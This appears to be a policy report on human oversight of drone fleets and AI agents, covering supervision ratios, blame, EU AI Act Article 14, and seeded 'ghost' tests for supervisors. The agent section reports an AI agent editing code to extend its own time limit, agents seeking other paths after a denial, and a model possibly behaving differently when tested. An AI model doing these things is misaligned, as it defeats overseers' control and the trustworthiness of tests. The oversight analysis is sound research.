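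Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) think the right question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible. A drone service could pass a similar test if the risk to people on the ground is very low and they get something in return, perhaps because drones replace more dangerous delivery vans. It would be harder to justify over a neighbourhood that gets the noise and the risk but no deliveries.

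The most practical reply is to hold the organisation responsible. Philip Pettit (2007) argues that a company can be responsible in its own right, because it can form judgements and act on them. He discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found the company careless at every level, but the courts convicted nobody. Pettit points out that if only individuals can be responsible, companies have a reason to organise themselves so that no individual is clearly at fault.

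It is cheaper for a drone company to keep one employee who is always formally at fault. Elish suggests that operators absorb responsibility when complex systems leave gaps in it. The supervisor's formal role can make a gap look closed, so nobody looks for the people who approved the software or decided how many aircraft each supervisor oversees. Holding the company responsible would remove much of its reason to keep such an employee. But it shouldn't excuse individual managers, since a fine falls mostly on shareholders.

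### Does taking the job mean accepting the blame?

A company could reply that its supervisors knew the job made them responsible for every aircraft. In response to Sparrow, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose a stronger version of this idea, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person agrees beforehand to be responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to the harm. Government ministers sometimes do something similar when they resign over mistakes by officials they have never met.

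A supervisor can agree to report accidents, answer questions, accept the loss of the job and even pay, as an insurer does. But agreeing to be responsible can't make someone guilty of failing to do the impossible, just as paying for a burnt house doesn't make an insurer guilty of starting the fire. People do deserve blame for neglecting a duty they have accepted, as Vasquez arguably did.

Consent also requires knowledge and a real choice. A new supervisor would need to know roughly how many emergencies to expect in a year and how many of those no one could fix from the desk. Few companies are likely to include these figures in a job advertisement. The supervisor would also need to be able to refuse a tenth or fiftieth aircraft mid-shift without being punished.

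Champagne and Tonkens had in mind a person of sufficiently high standing, a description that does not really fit someone earning $45 an hour with two weeks of training. Their proposal suits a chief executive or senior manager much better, because these people can change the ratio or ground the fleet, and their pay could reasonably include compensation for taking the blame.

### What the regulators answered

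At the July 2025 meeting of the m:N Working Group, someone asked a panel of aviation regulators from the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Brazil and Eurocontrol how to keep the human out of a "moral crumple zone". Aptima's summary of the discussion records no solution. The panellists said that automation moves decisions into the software and changes who holds authority. They also said that a person who may have to take over must monitor the aircraft, understand the situation and be ready to act. They concluded that the human's role was not changing much, apart from a slight shift in scope.

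That conclusion is hard to accept, because a person who has to be ready to rescue any of fifty aircraft has a very different job from a pilot who flies one. A duty to be ready also makes the problem worse if nobody checks that the supervisor can fulfill it, because after a crash the supervisor is faulted for not meeting a standard that may have been impossible to meet.

Two of the panel's other points are more useful. The panellists said that supervisors need regular tasks to stay aware of what is happening, and that this affects how many aircraft each should supervise. That would tie the number of aircraft to what a person can do. Earlier in the session, they had also agreed that the business remains accountable, along with the person who put the aircraft in the air.

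At the same meeting, Andy Lacher of NASA distinguished explicit accountability, which laws and regulations define, from implicit accountability, which people infer from training and procedures. Crumple zones probably form most easily where accountability is implicit, because if no document specifies who is accountable for the choice of ratio, people will tend to infer that it is the person at the screen. Lacher also noted that aviation has a history of "just culture", which tries to understand what causes problems and to build trust. A supervisor who expects to be blamed has good reason not to report alerts they nearly missed, which the company needs to know about before it adds more aircraft.

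## Human oversight of other AI systems

Many software developers now do work similar to drone supervision. They give a goal to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out the steps by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents stop and ask for permission before a risky step, which puts the developer in the loop. This ought to be a stronger position than a drone supervisor's, because the agent waits for an answer before it acts.

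### How often people catch a dangerous request

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Planting a dangerous command and counting who refuses it is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks like fatigue or habit, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest.

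The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check. But a developer three times as careful as these testers would still have missed more than half of the commands.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A drone supervisor's contribution should also be measured by what it adds to the best automatic response available, and by that measure the testers contributed almost nothing. Anthropic made the automated check the default for several of its subscription plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes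 sense only if they review them much more carefully than the testers reviewed commands. They might, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, although they may often do so because they prefer another approach.

Better information helps people refuse unsafe requests, but it takes time to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

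With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of every step, and 24% when the interface stated the combined effect of those steps. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, so the evidence is stronger for giving people more information than for any particular way of presenting it.

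The typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best interface. At 33 seconds each, 300 requests would take two and three-quarter hours. Three hundred requests is realistic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. It examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched the requests off. In 31, the request had shown a command without making its effect clear.

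In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the ordinary prompt, which hid the relevant history. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. The people and tasks differed, but the low-prevalence effect would predict such a gap, because half the requests shown to the volunteers were unsafe, while the testers saw only one dangerous command per session.

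### Problems that don't announce themselves

Developers can also check an agent's finished work, but they may check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code that passed the available checks despite a defect. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem.

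Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that working developers have trouble reviewing code written by agents and sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. A drone supervisor who trusts a green status light makes the same kind of inference, which is reasonable only for faults that the light or the test can detect.

### What changes with experience

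People give AI agents more freedom as they get used to them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

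Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible and would be a sensible way to supervise, but only some interruptions correct a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the errors that nobody interrupted, so the study can't show whether experienced users catch more errors. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

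*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because of fatigue or pressure to deliver, not necessarily because they trust it. On Anthropic's public interface for other companies' software, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is a little worrying because errors in complex tasks are presumably harder to find.

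### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of many AI systems. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are either on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III) or part of products that already have their own safety laws (Annex I). The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

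- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias when relying on the system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produced;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

This list covers noticing, understanding and changing the outcome fairly well, but it doesn't explicitly require that the overseer can act in time, which is the fourth step in the earlier test. It also doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee. A court could read both requirements into the word "effectively", but a drone company's lawyers would probably prefer the proposed American duty, which at least ties the number of aircraft to what a coordinator can manage safely.

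Article 14 names automation bias, which is an advance because it puts a psychological finding into law. But the article requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that the bias can persist even after training and explicit instructions to verify what the system does.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for the bias is also divided unevenly between the company that builds the system and the one that uses it. The builder designs the screen, while the company using the system sets the shifts, workload and targets. Article 26 requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company could meet these requirements and still give a highly capable overseer far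 too much to watch.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to the software that flies a delivery drone. The Act leaves AI in aircraft largely to the EU's aviation safety regulation, and the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules about AI safety components. Article 14 should apply to the software a police drone uses to identify faces, whatever rules govern the flying, because remote biometric identification is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses.

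Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The first date was originally 2 August 2026. The law that postponed it by 16 months came into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports, so companies weren't certain of the delay until days before the original date.

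### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments wrote human oversight into their rules well before AI agents became common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 such policies, which covered tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

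Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can get around the first by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Officials use their discretion under the second, but often badly. For example, American judges have frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found that they did so more harshly against Black defendants. Policies that take the third approach often recommend explaining the algorithm to its overseer, but experiments have found that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

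Green's second objection is that an oversight policy can do harm even if the overseer does no harm. It reassures the public about a tool that may not deserve their trust, and it moves the blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

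The first objection is too sweeping. Michigan once used software that accused people of unemployment fraud without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different, but the reviewers probably caught many errors. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. These results are compatible with a narrower version of the objection, since a system is unacceptable if 44% of its reviewed accusations are wrong, even though the reviewers are useful.

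Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions about people, where a judge may never learn whether an override was right. A supervisor who orders a drone to land finds out within minutes whether it landed safely, but not whether it would have been safe without the order. The second objection applies fully to drones, because a phrase like "a licensed drone pilot at the helm" can reassure the public even when the pilot can do very little.

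Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. The evidence requirement would suit drone regulators well. Public approval is harder to apply to drones because a city council is poorly placed to judge a queueing model, though it could reasonably decide whether residents want the flights.

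### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Legislators often require a human without deciding what that person should do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine possible roles, and one person may have several at once. The drone examples in the table were added for this report.

| Role | What the human is for | Example at the drone desk |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors and bias, or adapting a general rule to an unusual case | Choosing a field when the software has chosen a road |
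| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down | Pausing launches after a drone vanishes |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for a decision | Explaining to a resident why a drone landed in the garden |
| Dignitary | Making sure people aren't treated as mere data | Deciding whether a police drone should follow someone |
| Accountability | Answering for the outcome | Serving as pilot in command |
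| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the risk | Appearing in a brochure as the person in charge |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | Limiting how fast a fleet can grow, under a one-pilot-per-drone rule |
| Warm body | Preserving a job | Keeping a pilot employed |
| Interface | Linking the system to the people who deal with it | Talking to air traffic controllers |

The four-step test measures only the first two roles. A supervisor who could never save a drone might still be worth employing to talk to controllers. The problem arises when a regulator approves a fleet because it expects a human to correct the fleet's errors, but the person hired can only stand in or take the blame.

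Crootof and colleagues also warn that adding a person creates new ways to fail. In 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* distrusted a new navigation system that kept malfunctioning, so ran it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this disabled several safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realising it. The ship turned unexpectedly and collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. A manual override on a drone would need the same scrutiny as the automation it overrides.

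### Agents and aircraft compared

An AI agent that asks for permission can usually wait for hours with no harm except delay, while a drone waiting in the air uses up its battery. An agent that doesn't ask may delete a database faster than anyone can read the command. The agent's supervisor therefore often has either unlimited time to respond or none, with no close equivalent to the 20-second takeovers that matter so much when aircraft converge.

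The intermediate cases are mistakes that build up over many steps. Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns lasted under about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. If the agent misunderstands the goal in the fifth minute of one of these long turns, someone who checks every ten minutes can still prevent most of the wasted work.

Developers can often restore a file that an AI agent has changed, whereas nobody can undo an aircraft crash. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. At 33 seconds per action, a person could review those eight in less than five minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take over nine hours. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends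 a similar approach, with checkpoints that let developers undo unwanted effects instead of having to catch every problem beforehand.

This is probably the biggest advantage agents have over aircraft, but it has limits. An AI model made Anthropic's estimate by classifying the actions, and a system that relies on such a classification will sometimes let an irreversible action through. Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it. An unnoticed defect may spread into other work for months, and restoring the old version would then destroy everything people have built on the defective one.

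Engineers can list most of the ways a drone fails, such as a dead motor, a false altitude reading or a gust of wind, and can build an alarm for each. An AI agent's failures are harder to list because it can misunderstand an instruction in as many ways as a person can. When Sakana AI tested an agent for scientific research, some of the agent's experiments exceeded their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses this case to show how an agent can bypass a constraint to get a result.

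They also point out that people supervise agents without knowing where the agents are likely to fail. An agent can help by asking when it is unsure. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. How well an agent chooses when to ask greatly affects its supervisors' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems that were almost equally accurate without human review. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39% of its cases and the other 30%.

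Refusing an AI agent's request may not stop it from pursuing the task either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies a request, whereas a drone that receives "land now" doesn't search for a different way to finish its delivery.

After the two strikes on the crane in Tolleson, federal investigators published a timeline accurate to the second, which other companies could learn from. Evidence about AI agents, by contrast, comes mostly from user complaints and companies' studies of their own products. The 290 reports about agents and files show how oversight fails but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Passi and Singh call for independent reviews, access to the relevant records and clear procedures for reporting failures. Aviation's experience supports these proposals, although companies would have to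 remove a lot of private data from an agent's records before sharing them.

A worn motor is as likely to fail on a test flight as on a delivery in the same conditions. If inspectors watch 3,000 similar flights without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the unwatched flights are like the watched ones.

Software can break this assumption. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model could learn something similar in training if it is rewarded for good test results and can recognise tests from details such as invented file names. Three thousand clean runs would then be evidence only of how the agent behaves under observation. Aviation has few methods for this problem, because its inspectors can normally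 assume that an aircraft isn't responding to their presence.

### Which aviation findings carry over

The table gives a judgement on each of the main findings from aviation and the related laboratory work.

| Finding | Does it apply to AI agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People miss rare problems | Yes | A dangerous request can arrive among hundreds of safe ones that look similar |
| People check reliable automation less | Probably | Experienced users approve automatically more often, but this may partly be a better strategy |
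| A silent fault is much harder to catch than one with an alarm | Yes | Programmers noticed failed checks but missed defects that passed them |
| Unused skills fade | Yes, and it may matter more | A drone supervisor never needs to steer, but a code reviewer needs the programming skill that the agent replaces |
| Simultaneous problems form a queue | Partly | Agents that wait for an answer lose only time; agents that act without asking never join the queue |
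| Attention declines in the first half hour of a watch | Uncertain | Approving requests is a series of decisions, so habit may matter more than time on watch |
| Remote pilots need roughly 10 to 20 seconds to respond | No | The agent either waits for the person or acts before anyone could respond |
| A long safe record is good evidence of future safety | Less than for aircraft | The agent's tasks change constantly, and it might behave differently when nobody is checking |

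## How to test whether a supervision ratio is still real

A supervisor may well pay more attention during an inspection than on an ordinary shift. A company that wants to know what its supervisors usually catch therefore has to test them on ordinary shifts, without telling them when. It can do this with seeded anomalies, which are simulated faults that appear among the real flights.

The safest way to stage a test emergency is probably to add a simulated "ghost" drone to the supervisor's screen. The ghost takes off, flies a normal route and then develops a fault. The supervisor's commands go to a simulator, so no healthy aircraft has to land. The software reveals the test once the supervisor has dealt with the fault or the time has run out, and removes the ghost immediately if a real drone needs help. The company can add two ghosts to see how supervisors cope with two emergencies at once.

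### Four measurements

Each step of the four-step test needs its own measurement, and each measurement can mislead.

| Step | What to measure | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The share of failing ghosts that the supervisor spots | Someone who treats every odd reading as a fault scores 100% |
| Understand | Correct answers about an aircraft chosen at random, and the time taken to give them | If most drones are healthy, always answering "healthy" scores well |
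| Act in time | The share of ghosts that get a useful command within the time budget | An average hides the slowest responses and may leave out people who never responded |
| Change the outcome | Ghosts saved with the supervisor's commands, minus those the software saves alone | Counting every safe landing credits the supervisor with the software's work |

Some ghosts should stay healthy for the whole flight, so that the company can also count false alarms.

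To measure understanding, the software could pick one drone, say number 43, and prompt the supervisor to say whether anything is wrong with it and where it should land if it had to come down now. The display should stay on, because the test measures how long the supervisor takes to find the answer. A supervisor who needs 25 seconds to find the right answer can't help in an emergency that leaves 20. The questions also need varied answers, which some questions in the Oregon State trials with Wing's pilots lacked.

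The last measurement requires running each ghost flight twice in the simulator, once with the supervisor's commands and once without. Suppose the software alone would save 60 of 100 failing ghosts. The supervisor saves 25 of the other 40, but loses 5 of the 60 by interfering. The company could truthfully report that 80 of the 100 landed safely under supervision, but the supervisor's net contribution is 20. Researchers seldom measure anything like this. ASSURE found that very few of the studies it reviewed used safety measures such as lost aircraft or airspace violations.

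### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a supervisor succeeds in each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is $p^n$. If *p* were 0.95, the supervisor would manage 58 in a row 5.1% of the time and 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. After 59 successes without a failure, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. In general, it needs

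$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

which gives 299 for a success rate of 99%. Allowing some failures makes the test longer.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show 95% | Tests needed to show 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Fifty-nine responses are also enough to check the slow tail of takeover times. The chance that all 59 would be faster than the true 95th percentile is again 4.8%, so the slowest is very probably at or beyond it. If the slowest response took 18 seconds and the time budget is 20 seconds, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of responses would be in time.

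Real emergencies are too rare for this. If one occurs every 500 hours on watch, a supervisor working full time would need 29,500 hours, or nearly 15 years, to encounter 59 of them, and 75 years to encounter 299. A company with 100 supervisors could collect 59 in about seven weeks by pooling their results, but the average could be high even if a few of them missed almost everything. With one failing ghost per eight-hour shift, each supervisor completes 59 tests in 12 weeks.

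A supervisor who succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 tests without a failure, so one failure is weak evidence that a supervisor is bad. But a regulator with a small budget could find the worst arrangements with a handful of tests. The supervisor in the earlier example, who saves 51% of aircraft, has only a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

Testing the whole sequence also takes fewer trials than testing each step separately. If four steps are equally reliable, each must work about 98.7% of the time for the sequence to work 95% of the time, and showing that for a single step takes more than 230 successes. Measuring the steps separately is still useful for finding out why supervisors fail.

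### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have tested people in this way for decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. The idea is older than airport security, and *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent described in 1964.

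The best evidence that threat image projection works comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put a fake threat in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

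Screeners who found more fake threats also found more real items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly 50%. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, while their average on the fake images rose to around 90% over the four years. A drone company should likewise expect its supervisors to do worse in a real emergency than with ghosts. Ghost scores are more useful for comparing people, or tracking one control room over time, than for estimating how many real faults supervisors will catch.

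Comparing individuals takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It took about 100 fake images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a first indication. Results that affect someone's job should reach at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. At one test per shift, a drone company would need between seven months and well over a year to run that many. If it dismissed people after one bad month of tests, it would mostly be dismissing them for bad luck.

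Spreading the tests over real shifts also shows when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which checkpoint screeners with a high workload began to miss more fake threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but the decline grew faster as the shift went on. A drone company could use such data to decide how often to rotate its supervisors, instead of relying on an interval from laboratory research.

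### Tests that supervisors recognise

Fake images sometimes look unrealistic, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 fake images to 83 professional screeners. About one in six had this flaw, which made the threat easier to find. But the effect on the airport's results was small. Without the flaw, its screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of the fake threats instead of 11.7%.

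Easy tests distorted the results much more than recognisable ones. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the fake threats in simple, uncluttered bags, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. The equivalent at a drone desk would be a ghost aircraft whose motor stops outright with a loud alarm. A company that seeds mostly such faults will get excellent scores but learn little about whether its supervisors notice slow failures that set off no alarm.

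Some baggage systems test screeners with complete images of bags prepared in advance, which lets staff discard unrealistic ones. This works only where screeners can't see that the bag in front of them doesn't match the image. Drone companies don't have this limitation because a remote supervisor never sees the aircraft. They can prepare entire simulated flights and check them before use.

Ghosts also make emergencies seem common. With one per shift, a supervisor who meets a real emergency every 500 hours would see about 62 ghost emergencies for each real one. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the ghosts should improve the oversight as well as measure it, and airports use fake threats partly for this reason. But this means the result holds only while the testing continues, so a company that tests its supervisors for 12 weeks and then switches off the ghosts can't keep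 quoting the score.

Supervisors may also start to assume that any drone in trouble is a ghost. Buser and colleagues warn of a related mistake by airport screeners, who may think a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat. They therefore consider covert tests necessary too. A drone company could occasionally send a real aircraft off course over an empty field without warning the supervisor.

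### Gaming the tests

Organisations that depend on good results have sometimes helped the people they were testing. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) reports that from August 2003 to May 2004, managers at the airport had covert testers followed by camera and on foot, and the control centre told checkpoints when a tester was coming. This went on until an employee refused to pass on descriptions of the testers. DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) also found that a 2006 email from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had revealed its test methods and one undercover tester's appearance.

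Results can also be too good without such obvious cheating. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told the US Senate that the TSA had hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in earlier ones run by local TSA staff. The TSA was still looking for the cause, but the comparison is a strong reason not to let a drone company be the only one testing its own supervisors.

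Missing results are another problem. Nearly 14% of US airports reported no fake-image results at all in the 2013 fiscal year. GAO, the congressional watchdog for which Grover testified, attributed the gaps to incompatible software and machines that couldn't upload results automatically. Even if nobody meant to hide anything, the airports that didn't report could have been the worst ones. A drone regulator could remove the temptation to withhold poor results by counting every missing result as a failure.

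A drone company could also inflate its scores by inserting ghosts only in quiet hours or restarting the count after every failure. A supervisor whose true success rate is exactly 95% has less than a 5% chance of passing the 59-test run, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the ghosts and their timing, fix the number of tests beforehand, and receive every result. Supervisors in the same room should get different ghosts so they can't warn each other.

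Even honest results are useless if nobody acts on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that five months after a critical audit of its checkpoints, the TSA had not responded. The proposed Part 108 would make the operations supervisor responsible for ensuring that staff training is adequate, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Poor scores should therefore go to that supervisor, who can change the training or the number of aircraft.

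### Faults nobody thought to seed

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find. Drone companies can start with the 38 unexpected events and ten distractions described in ASSURE's work on deliveries, then add accidents at other companies, such as the two crane strikes at Tolleson. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a later report on the TSA, called for covert tests to reflect risk more closely. For drones, that would mean more ghosts with the faults most likely to hurt someone.

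No library of anomalies is complete, but a company can estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that the chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events so far. If a company has recorded 200 real anomalies, and 12 of them were the only one of their kind, about 6% of future anomalies will be of a new kind. Even perfect test results on every known kind could then support a claim of only 94% success overall. The 6% figure is probably too low, because faults that nobody noticed never entered the records.

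The company can learn something about the other 6% by inventing new faults and recording how supervisors respond the first time they see each one. If supervisors handle 96% of familiar test faults but only 60% of new ones, the 60% is a better guide to how they would handle an unexpected fault in flight. Outsiders should invent some of the faults, because the company's own engineers are likely to overlook the same things in the tests that they overlooked in the design. Unusual tests are hard to compare, though. Grover's team left the TSA's most inventive covert tests out of its review because they differed between airports.

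### Testing again after approval

A software update, a new display or a busier delivery area can make an old result obsolete. A control room with ten desks, two shifts a day and one ghost per desk per shift produces 100 results every five days. Suppose the company reviews its procedures whenever at least ten of those results are failures. If the true success rate stays at 95%, about 3% of the five-day periods will lead to an unnecessary review. If the rate falls to 80%, the company will almost certainly notice within a week. A smaller company would need longer to collect as many results, which is a reason to allow it fewer aircraft per supervisor until it has them.

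### A fixed cap on the ratio

New Zealand allows at most three agricultural drones per pilot. The best argument for such a cap is that it is easy to enforce. An inspector can count the aircraft on a screen in a minute, whereas checking a success rate takes dozens of tests and trust in whoever ran them. A supervisor can also point to the cap when a manager wants to add more drones. A low cap also limits the harm while regulators know little about how well people supervise several drones at once.

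People who hold this view don't have to think the ratio should stay fixed. Aptima's summary of the July 2025 regulators' meeting describes a trial in controlled airspace that New Zealand's aviation authority had proposed. The trial would start with two uncrewed aircraft on the same route, then move to more complex flights and eventually higher ratios.

A cap treats different jobs alike, even though three air taxis can keep a supervisor busier than 100 delivery drones. A low ratio doesn't guarantee real oversight either, since the safety driver in Tempe had only one car to watch.

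A universal cap would be the right policy if seeded tests showed performance collapsing at about the same number of aircraft in very different operations. That seems unlikely, because existing estimates vary widely. A more plausible reason for a cap would be evidence that companies routinely game the tests. A cap is cruder than a limit based on test results, but inspectors could still enforce it when those results can't be trusted.

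### A ratio approved on demonstrated performance

Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol told the July 2025 meeting that European ratios depend on the operator's certificate and a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which analyzes what could go wrong on a particular kind of flight. The limit reflects the expected workload, including in emergencies, and the regulator must be convinced that the operation is safe. In the United States, the FAA's Tim Beglau said the agency had reviewed research on how people and software handle emergencies and how closely a person must monitor each aircraft, and had turned it into a checklist for Part 108. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) describes the proposed rule as a unified, risk-based replacement for case-by-case waivers.

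Supporters argue that the ratio should be based on evidence because operations differ so much. An evidence-based ratio also rewards companies for improving their software, since they can then ask for more aircraft per supervisor.

*Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)* (Ljungren and McLaughlin, 2024) describes how one FAA-funded project worked out how many security drones one person could supervise. The team listed every task that needed the operator's attention and automated as many as it could, such as sending a drone with a low battery to a safe landing place. It then calculated the largest number of drones whose remaining tasks one person could handle, and checked that number in simulations and flight tests with operators of varying ability. A second person could take over a drone if the operator was too busy. The work supported an FAA waiver.

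This method is sensible and far better than picking a round number. But the published account gives neither the ratio nor the operators' success rates, so outsiders can't tell how many emergencies the ratio is based on. The European limit has a similar gap if it is based only on expected workload, which is a poor measure of awareness.

Better tools may come from NASA's working group on multi-aircraft flights, which is developing ways to simulate human interventions thousands of times before a company applies to the FAA, according to Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*. Another of its teams is working on measures of workload, system performance and safety. The simulations will need realistic figures for how often and how fast people respond, and seeded tests could supply them.

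Demonstrated performance is the best policy if it turns out that scores on ghosts predict results in covert tests, as they did in baggage screening, that performance falls at very different numbers of aircraft in different operations, and that supervisors save a substantial number of aircraft that the software would lose. Even then, regulators should make each approval provisional and lower the ratio when scores fall.

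### Certified automation without a claim of human control

The third policy gives up the claim that a person controls each flight. The regulator certifies the automation for a function such as avoiding other aircraft, and the operating company is responsible for the results. Ljungren and McLaughlin write that at the top level of automation, the crew "never needs to be actively involved in flight tasks".

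Its supporters can fairly call it more honest. No remote supervisor is blamed for failing at an impossible task, and the company can spend the money on better software. People could still work in the control room, pausing the fleet or talking to air traffic controllers, without claiming to fly the aircraft.

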